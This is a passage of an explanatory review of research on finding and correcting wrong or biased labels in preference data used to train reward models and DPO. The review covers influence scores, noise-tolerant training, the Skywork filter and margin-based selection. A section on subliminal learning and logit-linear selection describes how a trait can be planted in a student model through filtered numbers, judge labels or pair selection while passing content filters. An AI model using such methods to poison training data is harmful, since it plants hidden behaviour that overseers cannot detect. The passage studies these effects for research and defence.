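The method needs few examples once the direction is known. Average AUC levelled off at about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. By contrast, adding up to 50 examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt did not make it better at spotting the errors.

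But those few examples have to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues replaced the validation set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, another human-rated dataset, again choosing pairs whose better answer was shorter. The AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as for the simple confidence score. HelpSteer2 contains real users' requests to ChatGPT, from single keywords to long instructions, with answers from a newer model, while HH-RLHF consists mostly of plain questions. Carefully labelled examples from another project may therefore be of little use.

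### Reversing the suspect labels

Min and colleagues next reversed the labels with the highest influence scores and retrained the reward model. When they reversed as many labels as they had planted, accuracy on the short-answer validation set rose from 49.9 to 59.4 percent, close to the 58.5 percent reached with the original labels. Reversing one and a half times as many raised it to 64.1 percent but lowered accuracy on the long-answer set to 38.1 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the original labels. Relative to the original labels, the reversals had replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones.

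Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals also corrected length bias that was in HH-RLHF from the start, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the original labels. When weighted by the sizes of the two validation sets, the published length results imply an overall accuracy of about 49 percent even for the model trained on the original labels, which is no better than guessing. Reversing labels changed how much the reward models favoured short answers, but there is little sign that it made them better at recognising good answers.

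The sycophancy results are more convincing. Overall accuracy was about 64 percent with the planted errors, 68 percent with the original labels and 70 percent after the largest number of reversals. But the two validation sets contain only 321 pairs, so the difference between 68 and 70 percent is seven pairs.

To see whether the method finds real errors, Min and colleagues also ran it on HH-RLHF without planting any errors. Two of the paper's authors and two other people judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones. They picked the more helpful and honest answer in each pair, or called a tie, without seeing the original label. In the table below, "mislabelled" means their judgement contradicted the original label.

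| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Reversing all 100 length suspects would correct 47 labels but make 38 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of nine. Dropping them would remove the 47 errors but also lose the 38 correct labels. The scores look most useful for choosing which pairs people should recheck, since a reviewer would find more than three times as many errors among the suspects as in a random sample. The advantage is smaller for sycophancy, where the random sample had 33 apparent errors.

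The checkers' judgements are the reference labels, but they are not fully independent of the hypothesis. Checkers can see which answer is longer even when the original label is hidden, so an author who expects length bias may lean towards the shorter one. This would inflate the error count most among the suspects, because the method selects pairs in which a long answer won.

### Alice and Bob

Influence scores could also help labellers change how they judge. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labellers, an expert called Alice, who can label only a few pairs, and a non-expert called Bob, who labels many. Both use the same human ratings of HelpSteer2 answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weight them differently. Alice's weights, in that order, are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she counts verbosity against an answer. One version of Bob uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and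 3.

Suppose a concise answer scores 4, 4, 1 and 1 on the four qualities, and a padded one scores 3, 4, 2 and 3. Alice's totals are 6.1 for the concise answer and 4.9 for the padded one. Bob's are 14.5 and 22.5, so he chooses the padded answer.

Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, Bob, who labelled 8,218 training pairs, and Alice, who labelled 432 validation pairs. They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed how much each of his pairs influenced the model's loss on Alice's pairs. They treated the half of Bob's pairs with the higher scores as probable mistakes, and fitted new weights for him that best separated the two halves. Averaged over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points from 73 percent. Two distance-based detectors, used in place of influence scores, made his labelling worse. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for a reasonable correction.

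The reward model's accuracy improved much less, by 2.2 points. The simulation also assumes that Bob judges each quality exactly as Alice does and only weights the qualities wrongly. A real non-expert may misjudge whether a medical answer is correct, and new weights wouldn't fix that.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some methods leave wrong labels in the dataset and change the training to reduce the damage those labels do. Researchers test these methods by reversing a known share of labels, training on the result and comparing the final models. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) does this for several variants of DPO and also shows mathematically why the kind of planted error matters.

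For a pair of answers A and B, the reward gap that DPO ideally learns is

gap = log(q / (1 − q))

where q is the probability that the recorded label favours A. If careful labellers would favour A 90 percent of the time, the gap should be 2.20. Random reversal of 20 percent of labels lowers q to 0.74 and the gap to 1.05. If A is instead the shorter answer, and labellers reverse three quarters of the judgements that should favour it and none of the others, q is 0.225 and the gap is −1.24.

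Weighting the labels can cancel the shift. If labels for A get weight g_A in training and labels for B get g_B, the learned gap becomes

gap = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g_A / g_B)

With 20 percent random error, labels for A need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for B to restore the correct gap of 2.20. With length bias, they need 31 times the weight. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a weighting function tuned on clean labels finds the right ratio for both random and systematic errors.

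Their practical method doesn't need clean labels. A small network sets each pair's weight from the model's implicit rewards for the two answers. To train this network, they translate the prompt into Chinese and back into English, and push the model to keep its confident preferences the same. This can expose a preference that depends on how the prompt happens to be worded. But a model that always prefers the longer answer would still pass, because the translation doesn't change the answers.

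The experiments could not reveal this weakness because all the planted errors were random. Qu and colleagues reversed 20, 30 or 40 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and in a dataset of summaries, then trained Llama-2-7B with each method. GPT-5.1 compared the outputs with those of standard DPO on 800 prompts. On HH-RLHF with 30 percent of labels reversed, their method won 74 percent of the comparisons. Dr.DPO, which uses a more robust form of the loss, won 61 percent, and rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed error rate, won 50 percent. The simplest method, cDPO, which replaces each label with a softer one, won 14 percent and lost more than it won.

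With 40 percent of the labels reversed, the three leading methods each won 40 to 41 percent of comparisons, still more than they lost. The network barely distinguished correct labels from reversed ones at that rate, giving untouched pairs an average weight of 0.519 and reversed pairs 0.498, so most of the remaining gain over standard DPO probably had another cause. On the summaries, the network still separated the two groups at the same error rate, with average weights of 0.565 and 0.413.

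Qu and colleagues also trained a version that tuned the weights on clean labels. It did about as well as the version that didn't use clean labels, winning 73 percent of comparisons on HH-RLHF with 30 percent of the labels reversed. That fits the earlier result that correcting random errors doesn't require clean labels. Clean labels might well have made a large difference with a planted preference for length, but the experiments didn't test that case.

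### Traits that pass a content filter

A filter that reads examples for signs of bias can only work if the examples contain such signs. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

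1. A teacher model receives a system prompt (a standing instruction) stating that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
2. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 25,800 number lists, using Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. In the setting with the strongest effect, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time.

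A likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting parameters can match those numbers by becoming more like a model that has received the instruction, so it also comes to like cats. Researchers dispute the details. One account is that the effect comes from a few positions in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these positions during training removes the effect.

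A stricter content filter wouldn't help, because the trait is spread over the frequencies of numbers in thousands of lists, and no single list contains anything for it to find. The self-generated refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* also involve a shared base model and an instruction missing from the training data. The developers want the refusals to carry over, but other effects of the instruction could too.

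The effect depends on the training method. The 87 percent figure comes from a run using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The matrices had rank 1, the most restrictive setting. When Feng and colleagues trained all the weights on the same lists, the student named the cat only 3 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded from similar results that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, since it peaked at middle ranks and vanished in full training. Feng and colleagues found that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the trait strongly, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion no longer holds.

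Other limits have held up better. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but 13 percent of the time with no system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Most experiments test simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and it remains unclear how many complex behaviours can spread this way.

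A variant called phantom transfer uses ordinary answers instead of numbers. The teacher model answers everyday requests while favouring a target such as the United Kingdom, and a rule and an AI judge remove answers that refer to it. The judge is given the target and checks for subtle signs of it, yet student models still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues recount later work that found faint traces in the filtered answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. Phantom transfer therefore shows that a particular content filter missed something, whereas number lists contain no meaning for such a filter to detect. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless-looking synthetic data can also pass on social biases.

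### Hidden traits in labels, scores and selection

In preference training, a judge model can pass on a trait without writing any of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. They then computed how much more probable each list was under a judge told to love an animal than under the same judge with a neutral instruction. They used the list with the largest increase as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest as the rejected answer.

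After DPO on these pairs, the student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control model did on 80 percent of 50 questions about favourite animals for cats and 96 percent for lions, but only 44 percent for pandas. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered these figures to 2, 4 and 28 percent, so the direction of the labels clearly mattered for cats and lions.

The effect was much less reliable when the judge gave a written verdict, as a developer's AI judge usually does. When Magistrali and colleagues told an ordinary judge to love an animal and asked it to name the better of two lists, students trained on its labels favoured the animal less often than students trained on the reversed labels. Judges that had already acquired the preference through training gave mixed results.

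In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether judges pass on their preferences to a student model when their scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student writes eight lists of numbers or invented syllables for each prompt, and training favours the lists to which the judge assigns the highest probability. They found transfer in 17 of 48 settings, after excluding two of the 48 as invalid. The effects were small. In the example they give to show the size, the relative likelihood of two animal names changes by about 7 percent. They did not detect transfer when the judge and student came from different model families, which suggests that developers could use a judge from another family as a precaution, though failing to detect a small effect is weak evidence that it's absent. They also report that judges made to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive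 answers passed these traits on to students' answers.

For a filter, the most worrying result is that selection alone can plant a trait. Logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues tested, starts from an existing preference dataset and changes neither the answers nor the labels. It scores each pair by how far an instruction s, such as one to love owls, shifts a model π towards the chosen answer:

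w = [log π(chosen | prompt, s) − log π(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log π(chosen | prompt) − log π(rejected | prompt)]

If the model favours the chosen answer by 5 with the instruction and by 2 without it, the pair's score is 3. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them with DPO. Feng and colleagues applied it to HH-RLHF and three other public datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that such training strengthens the trait more than training on a random subset, and cites earlier evidence that the effect also occurs in students based on other models.

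Comparing the selected pairs with reference labels would not expose the trait, because every original label could be correct. The share of long, flattering or evasive chosen answers could also stay the same. Whether the trait appears also depends on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on pairs selected from SHP, a dataset of human preferences, with different values of β. A higher β holds the student closer to its reference copy. The students barely acquired the liking for owls when β was 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it.

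## Human checks of a filter for 40 million preference pairs

Researchers who plant errors in a dataset know where those errors are, but in a real dataset someone has to judge the filter's decisions by hand. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI did this for a collection of 40 million preference pairs, which they filtered to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. They concluded that the filter reduces systematic bias rather than amplifying it. Their evidence that the filter corrects errors is good, but their evidence that it reduces bias is weaker, because the team's own idea of a good answer shaped every step and may have shaped the final check as well.

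### Verified labels first, then an automatic filter

The pairs came from more than 40 public sources. In over 99 percent of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both. The team reserved all the pairs with original human labels for the first stage, which ran for eight rounds.

In each round, language models first wrote a description of every pair. The description gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that pair. Labellers then verified some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The team labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000, or at most 0.3 percent of the collection.

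The verified labels determined what the AI judges worked on next. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the judges' labels, tested it on the verified pairs, and fetched more pairs like the ones it found difficult. For each verified pair, the number fetched was at most

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, or 8 · (1 − p) rounded up if p > 0.5

where p is the probability the reward model gave to the verified label. A pair it got wrong brought in eight similar ones, and a pair with p at 0.7 brought in three. The AI judges then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar verified pairs in their instructions as examples.

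In the second stage, two reward models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. One was the best model from the first stage, trained on the AI judges' labels, and the other was trained only on verified labels. A pair stayed in the dataset if the verified-label model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one and either the first-stage model or the AI judges agreed. The filter required no minimum difference in scores.

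Suppose a public dataset marks the one-sentence refusal as better than answer A, the careful reply about paracetamol. If the verified-label model scores A higher, the pair goes into a discard pool. The filter kept about 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For an experimental version of the reward model, the team also put discarded pairs back with their labels flipped, which would make A the chosen answer in this example.

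The verified-label model adds outside information because it was not trained on the labels it filtered, unlike the scorer in the 1,000-pair length example.

### How often people agreed with the filter

Liu and colleagues tested the second stage by having people judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. Agreement means that people chose the original label for a kept pair or the reversed label for a flipped pair. The team repeated the test using two reward models from its earlier Skywork series to do the filtering.

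| Reward model used as filter | Agreement on kept pairs (%) | Agreement on flipped pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 8 billion parameters | 69 | 57 |
| Earlier model, 27 billion parameters | 72 | 61 |
| Both earlier models | 71 | 60 |
| Best first-stage model | 78 | 79 |
| Verified-label model | 84 | 88 |
| Both new models | 86 | 92 |

The difference matters most for flipped pairs. Out of 100 flips, the smaller earlier model would correct 57 labels and make 43 wrong, for a net gain of 14 correct labels. The new filter would correct 92 and make 8 wrong, for a net gain of 84.

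Requiring the two earlier models to agree gave no better results than using the larger one alone. A rough estimate suggests that it would have helped if their errors were independent. If the new filter's agreement rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, people would agree with about 59 percent of the original labels. Given that rate, two independent filters as accurate as the earlier models should reach about 80 percent agreement with people on the pairs they both keep and 75 percent on those they both flip. The actual figures were 71 and 60 percent, so the two models probably share many of their mistakes, and their agreement could not replace verified labels.

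The verified-label model did nearly as well alone as with the second model added. Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs people judged. With 200 in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the gains of 2 and 4 points from adding the second model could be chance. The lead over the earlier models is too large to be chance unless the samples were tiny.

All these figures are overall error rates, and a dataset can have few errors and still be biased. Suppose people disagree with 140 of 1,000 kept labels. If the longer answer wrongly won in 70 of those pairs and the shorter in the other 70, the labels have no length bias. If the longer answer wrongly won in all 140, they favour length by 14 points. Agreement is 86 percent in both cases. Detecting such a bias requires breaking the disagreements down by length, style or refusal, but the team published only totals.

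The check also reveals little about the biases of human labellers. Because the first stage had taken all the pairs with original human labels, the second-stage filter mainly corrected labels from language models and other automatic methods.

### A more direct test of style

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, offers better evidence about bias toward style. In its "normal" pairs, the right and wrong answers have a similar style, while in its "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The drop in accuracy between the two measures how easily style misleads a reward model. Accuracy fell from 74.2 to 49.3 percent for a slightly updated version of the earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, from 95.0 to 86.5 percent for the new model built on Llama 3.1, and from 96.9 to 93.5 percent for the version also trained with flipped pairs.

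The flipped pairs therefore helped most where judging by style would lead to the wrong answer. This is to be expected if many of the discarded labels had rewarded style, but the extra data may also have helped in other ways.

*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* raises the possibility that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, because the Llama-based model did far better than one built on the newer Qwen3 and trained on the same pairs. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 85.7 percent on normal pairs but 70.1 on hard ones. Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search later found no further leaks, but both checks could miss a paraphrased question. The gap between Llama and Qwen3 is still weak evidence of leakage, because the choice of base model may matter a great deal. A model built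 on Gemma 2, from a third family, averaged 82.8 on seven benchmarks, between Qwen3's 79.3 and Llama's 85.8. Even the Qwen3 model was less easily misled by style than the earlier Skywork model.

### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models with parts of the process missing. The scores below are averages over several reward-model benchmarks and come from an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset.

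| Training data | Seed data only | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, with flipped pairs added | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, with flipped pairs added | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

Without human guidance, the best reward model passed every pair whose label it agreed with, and AI judges decided the rest without seeing any verified examples. This filter gained 2 points over unfiltered data after eight rounds, while the guided filter gained almost 7. The comparison may understate the value of the verified labels, because they had helped to choose the pairs that both filters worked on. The comparison covers only the first stage, since the team did not run the second stage without human guidance.

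Flipping labels raised the score by 4 points when people had guided the filter. Without their guidance, flipping lowered the score in six of the eight rounds, which fits the low agreement with the earlier models' flips.

Human labels also helped little without supporting information and tools. In a separate experiment on the first round, the same labellers judged three sets of pairs, each under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, the score rose to 72.1, and with the full protocol, including search engines and language models, to 74.2.

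Reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labelling could just reflect existing differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 from the full protocol is much harder to explain this way. In a related comparison, filtering with AI judges and no human examples added only 0.1.

These gains may not carry over to judgements about safety. Several of the benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise correct mathematics, code or facts, tasks where a labeller with a search engine has an obvious advantage. A labeller can look up the toxic dose of paracetamol to check whether an answer is accurate, but must still judge whether a model should give that answer to someone who may be in despair.

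### Correction toward the team's own standard

Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the labelling. One author took part in preparing the seed data and more joined during the first stage. Liu and colleagues don't identify who judged the kept and flipped pairs in the final check. They may have been the same labellers, the authors or someone new. If they were the people who made the verified labels, the check mainly shows that the verified-label model learned to predict their choices. Using new people with the same guidelines would only partly fix this.

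If the team believed that a refusal is always the best reply to a question about overdose, its verified labels would favour refusals, and the verified-label model would learn to do the same. The filter would then flip the pairs in which answer A had won, and checkers with the same belief would approve. A panel of nurses from a poisons line might want to undo all of those flips, but the 92 percent figure would not include their judgments.

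In another experiment, the team had pairs with verified labels judged again in several ways and counted how often the new verdict matched the verified one. On subjective questions, people without AI tools matched it 76 percent of the time, unguided AI judges 63 percent, and AI judges that had seen similar verified pairs 84 percent. Such questions often have no right answer, so the guided judges had probably picked up some of the team's taste from those pairs.

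The choice of pairs made agreement easier as well. Labellers gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide, which removed evidence of how people differ. In the first stage, language models rated 6.2 percent of pairs as highly controversial. If the final check had a similar mix, the filter could have been wrong about every highly controversial pair and still reached 93.8 percent agreement. Requests for information and programming tasks made up 73 percent of the data, so they probably made up most of the check too.

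The team's standard for factual questions and code is probably close to anyone else's, because labellers can check answers by searching or running the code. They have no similar check for tone, caution and refusal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences and that the data may reflect annotators' biases. The AI-written guidelines may also introduce bias. In a sample of 500, people rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, but a biased guideline can seem reasonable to a reader who shares its assumptions.

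More than 95 percent of the pairs are in English, and about 2.5 percent are in Chinese. Still, *CroCo* (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version did better than earlier baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 other languages. Translated questions test whether a reward model can apply the same standard in another language, but they can't show whether people who grew up with that language would choose the same answers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests values and safety judgements across ten cultures, but the Skywork models it covers are from the earlier series.

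### Later tests by other researchers

Questions with known answers provide a check that doesn't depend on the Skywork team. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and two others. To measure sycophancy, it took the questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The three Skywork models then favored the wrong suggestion in 24, 31 and 43 percent of cases.

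The ideal figure is zero, but the other models did worse. The closest comparison is a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI that, like one of the Skywork models, was built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It sided with the user 58 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for that Skywork model. The Skywork data may well be better in this respect, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

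All five models penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with an admission that the speaker wasn't entirely sure, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. They also preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge. A filter with this bias would tend to drop pairs in which the preferred answer was suitably cautious.

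*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for biases nobody had listed in advance. A language model proposed features that might raise scores from the Llama-based Skywork reward model, and other language models rewrote answers with and without each feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model gave higher scores to answers with it and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, did not prefer those answers. Ten of the 17 candidates passed the final statistical test.

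A follow-up test used questions about events that had never happened. Adding invented details to the answers raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that the invented version would be preferred about 93 percent of the time, but the judge preferred it in only 16 percent of cases. The reward model also tended to score answers about politics higher when they had three spaces between words. Real answers almost never have this spacing, so people checking a random sample of labels would have had almost no chance of finding the bias.

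Wang and colleagues used an AI judge instead of people, which could matter for subtle questions of tone. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the result for invented details, because anyone who knew the events were fictitious would object to those details.

Fein and colleagues found that some reward models are biased against long answers, the opposite of the usual length bias. They took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model pad the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often after it was padded. Several newer ones, including the Llama-based Skywork model, chose it less often and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers from the training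 data went too far. They did not compare the Skywork models with versions trained on unfiltered pairs, so they could not establish whether this filter was responsible.

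## Comparisons of models trained on differently selected data

To find out whether a filter causes or removes a bias, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. They train identical copies of the model on different selections of data, using the same settings, and compare the results. They should train one copy on a random selection the same size as the filtered one, because filtering changes the amount of data as well as its content.

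Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train copies of two models on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Some copies were trained on all 48,908 pairs in their training set and others on 64 percent of them. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained model's responses to those of the same model before DPO on 805 general requests, counting a tie as half a win.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
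|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Largest gaps in GPT-4's ratings | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Largest gaps in a reward model's scores | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Middle range (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Pairs that the middle-range method dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The model trained on a random selection did about as well as the one trained on the full dataset, or slightly worse, so training on fewer pairs doesn't by itself explain why the models trained on filtered data improved. The figures measure which model the judge preferred, not whether a model refuses too often or pads its answers, so a filter could raise these figures and still make a labelling bias worse.

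### Clear-cut pairs or close ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pairs with a large gap between the two answers or pairs with a small one. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, keep pairs with a large gap. Their safety patch is a set of 50 learned vectors placed in front of the user's input, which steers a released model toward the behaviour of a safer one. In each pair, the safer model's answer is chosen and the released model's is rejected. For toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, they keep a pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.3 and the chosen answer scores no more than 0.5. They argue that a small gap gives a weak or misleading signal, and that a harmful chosen answer only teaches the model to rank harmful answers.

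Qi and colleagues' method keeps the tenth of the pairs with the smallest DPO implicit reward gaps. They tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter model on selections from four datasets, with GPT-4o as judge. Training on the close pairs gave a small advantage over training on a random tenth, 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on a length-adjusted win rate. On the Skywork data, even the random tenth gave better results than the full dataset, by 1.5 points. They also tested SelectiveDPO, which drops the pairs that are hard for a model. Limited to a tenth of the data, it did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets.

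Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found evidence for a compromise. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance improved as the rating gap widened. They attribute the poor results from close pairs to likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both answers less probable. For example, if both answers start with a log-probability of −20 and training moves the chosen one to −22 and the rejected one to −26, the loss falls because the log-probability gap has grown from 0 to 4, but the chosen answer becomes about seven times less probable. If both answers were refusals with slightly different wording, some of the lost probability could go to an answer that complies.

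MixDPO first trains with DPO on the pairs with wide rating gaps, in order from widest to narrowest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning to imitate the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. This should limit the damage from a wrong label, because DPO would train the model away from the better answer, whereas imitation only trains it on an answer that is nearly as good. GPT-4.1 judged the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

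| Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval, unadjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO gained 5 points on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score but lost nearly 4 on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. The AlpacaEval gain depends on which pairs the model imitates. When Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth with the next closest, the adjusted score fell to 8.7 percent, below that of ordinary DPO. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the score to 6.5 percent, and measuring the gap with a reward model instead of the original ratings lowered it to 7.1 percent. The ordinary DPO model came from another team's public release, so its training settings may also have differed.

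In a separate test, Pang and colleagues used pairs in which both answers had the same rating. LLaMA-3-8B's adjusted AlpacaEval score was 2.7 percent after training on 2,000 highly rated pairs and 2.9 percent after training on 2,000 poorly rated ones. This suggests that the quality of the chosen answer matters little for general helpfulness, but it doesn't count against Arif and colleagues' limit on harmful chosen answers, because AlpacaEval doesn't test safety.

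Zhang and colleagues argue against selecting the preference pairs with either the highest or the lowest influence scores. They scored 5,000 pairs, where a high score means that training on the pair should lower the loss on a validation set. They then continued training two small models on the lowest, middle and highest thirds separately. With the lowest third, the models came to favour the rejected answers in a test set. With the highest third, the average gap in favour of the chosen answers kept growing, but the test loss eventually rose, which suggests the models were fitting a few pairs very strongly at the expense of the others. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily.

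Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a model of 1 billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that took five minutes. One is the DPO implicit reward gap. The other, LossDiff, uses a copy of the model trained on the validation set:

LossDiff = loss of the current model on the pair − loss of the validation-trained copy on the pair

If the losses are 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.4, which means that learning the validation set has made the pair easier to fit. The filter keeps a pair if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it drops the tenth of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps, the part of the ranking that Qi and colleagues keep.

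Selecting data by the implicit gap alone did not improve the win rate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.4 percent when trained on all the data, 77.3 percent when trained on the middle 80 percent by implicit gap, and 84.4 percent when trained on the middle 80 percent by LossDiff. Most of the improvement therefore came from LossDiff, which uses a validation set. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the cut-offs for each model and published tuning curves on the same benchmarks as the final comparison, so their method's lead may be somewhat overstated.

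These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure the gap between two responses differently. Pang and colleagues use the difference between AI ratings, Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already finished preference training, and Zhang and colleagues use the model being trained. A pair can be clear-cut by one measure and close by another. For example, GPT-4 might rate a careful answer about paracetamol far above a refusal, while a cautious selector model scores the two equally. Zhang and colleagues also found less overlap between selections for models from different families, whereas Qi and colleagues' three selector models worked about equally well. These findings are compatible because different selections can be equally useful.

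### What a margin filter does to a labelling bias

Suppose a scorer adds 1 point to the longer answer's score in every pair, and its scores also determine the label, as GPT-4's ratings do in UltraFeedback. In the six pairs below, the longer answer is truly better in three and worse in three. A wide-margin filter keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 1 point, and a close-pair filter keeps the rest.

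| True lead of the longer answer | Gap according to the scorer | Answer labelled better | Label correct? | Filter that keeps the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −1.5 | Shorter | Yes | Wide-margin |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | Shorter | Yes | Close-pair |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Longer | No | Close-pair |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Longer | Yes | Wide-margin |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Longer | Yes | Wide-margin |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | Longer | Yes | Wide-margin |

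The wide-margin filter keeps four correct labels and drops the wrong one, so a comparison with reference labels would show that it had removed the bias. But the longer answer wins in three of the four pairs, so a model could fit those three by learning that longer is better. The close-pair filter keeps two pairs, one of which has the wrong label.

If the scorer adds 2 points for length instead, the wide-margin filter keeps four pairs in which the longer answer wins, one of them wrongly, and none in which the shorter answer wins. In this simple case, a wide margin removes the errors only if the threshold is at least as large as the scorer's bias, and even then it keeps more of the pairs that agree with the bias than of those that go against it.

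Pang and colleagues' results fit this account. SelectiveDPO, which drops hard pairs, beat ordinary DPO's unadjusted win rate by nearly 14 points, but its length-adjusted rate was slightly lower, so much of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers. The pattern was similar but much weaker with a second model, Mistral-7B. Pang and colleagues say MixDPO's imitation stage counteracts overly long answers, but the 22-point difference between its unadjusted and length-adjusted win rates suggests that length still helped it a great deal.

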